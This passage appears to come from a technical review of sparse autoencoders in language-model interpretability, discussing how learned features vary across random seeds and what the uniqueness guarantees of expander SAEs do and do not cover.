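In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs trained from different random seeds, which set the initial weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If the activations determined a single sparse dictionary and training always found it, the seed would affect only the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose found that the learned features depended on the seed in three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

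TopK clearly led in one experiment on planted data, but that experiment used the correct width and L0, and its features were equally common. This lead may therefore not carry over to language models.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. If a network had a million features and each SAE picked 131,000 of them at random, two SAEs would share only about 13% of their latents, even though every latent was correct. Real SAEs should agree more than that, because both gain most from representing the common features. The uniqueness theorems don't predict full agreement when the SAE is narrower than m.

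*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a latent similar to a given one would appear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

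In their synthetic model, SAEs with different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different directions. The theory allows this when features always occur together. Bhalla and colleagues propose a similar explanation for curved families, which is that different sets of local latents can cover the same curve equally well.

Comparing only decoder columns can understate how much two sparse autoencoders disagree. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct inputs equally accurately but activate different latents. For example, if two columns nearly coincide, one encoder can use the first where the other uses the second. The researchers therefore compare the latents' activity on individual inputs as well as the decoder columns' directions.

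Agreement between seeds is also limited evidence, because training can produce the same error in every run. For example, absorbed directions could appear each time.

### Expander SAEs and what their guarantee covers

Another response to the missing guarantees is to build a suitable structure into the decoder. In an expander SAE, Mendoza-Smith allows each decoder column only a few non-zero entries, fixing their positions at random before training and learning only their values. With seven entries per column, the decoder for Qwen2.5-3B has 114,688 learned values. A standard decoder has 293 times as many.

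The name comes from a property of the chosen positions. Let each column have q non-zero entries. A set of s columns can touch at most qs different coordinates of the activation, and the pattern is an *expander* if every set of up to 2k columns touches at least

(1 − ε)qs

coordinates, for some small ε. Codes fail to be unique only if some combination of at most 2k columns cancels to zero, which is difficult when most of the coordinates they touch belong to only one of the columns.

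The values matter too, because a column with nearly all its weight on one entry behaves as if it had fewer entries. Let β be √q times the largest absolute entry of any unit-length column, so β = 1 when all the non-zero entries have the same magnitude. Mendoza-Smith proves that every k-sparse code is unique if

2β²ε < 1

and that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the support if β²ε(2k + 1) < 1, with ε now referring to sets of up to k + 1 columns.

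The restriction makes reconstruction worse. The table below gives the share of the model's predictive performance that the reconstruction preserves, where 1 is the performance with the original activation and 0 is the performance with the activation set to zero:

| Model, layer 12, L0 of 64 | 7 entries, one pass | 7 entries, matching pursuit | 102 entries, one pass | Standard SAE, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
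| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The latents with seven entries were also harder to interpret. In a blind test on Pythia-70M, two language models rated their coherence at 2.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for those of a standard SAE. Latents with 200 entries per column scored 3.7.

None of the trained expander SAEs that Mendoza-Smith checked on Pythia-70M met the conditions for the guarantees. With 50 non-zero entries per column and an L0 of 64, the conditions must fail because a set of 128 columns has 6,400 non-zero entries and the activation has only 512 coordinates. This makes ε at least 0.92 and 2β²ε at least 1.84. With seven entries per column, the 64 latents active on a typical input had an ε of 0.36. The left side of the condition for matching pursuit is then at least 46, but it must be below 1. Recovery could still succeed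 when the conditions fail, and Mendoza-Smith presents them as motivation for the design.

Even if an expander SAE met the guarantee's conditions, the guarantee would apply only to its own decoder D: if an activation is a combination of at most k columns of D, no other combination of k columns produces it. On Qwen2.5-3B, the reconstruction with seven nonzero entries per column leaves about 58% of the squared length unexplained, so the activations are far from being such combinations.

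Perfect reconstruction wouldn't connect the guarantee to the network's features either. Any d perpendicular directions satisfy the restricted isometry property with δ = 0 and give every activation exactly one code. Rotating them gives another dictionary with the same guarantee but different codes, and at most one of the two can match the network's features. Similarly, redrawing the random positions in an expander decoder gives a different dictionary with an equally good guarantee, and neither set of positions depends on the language model.
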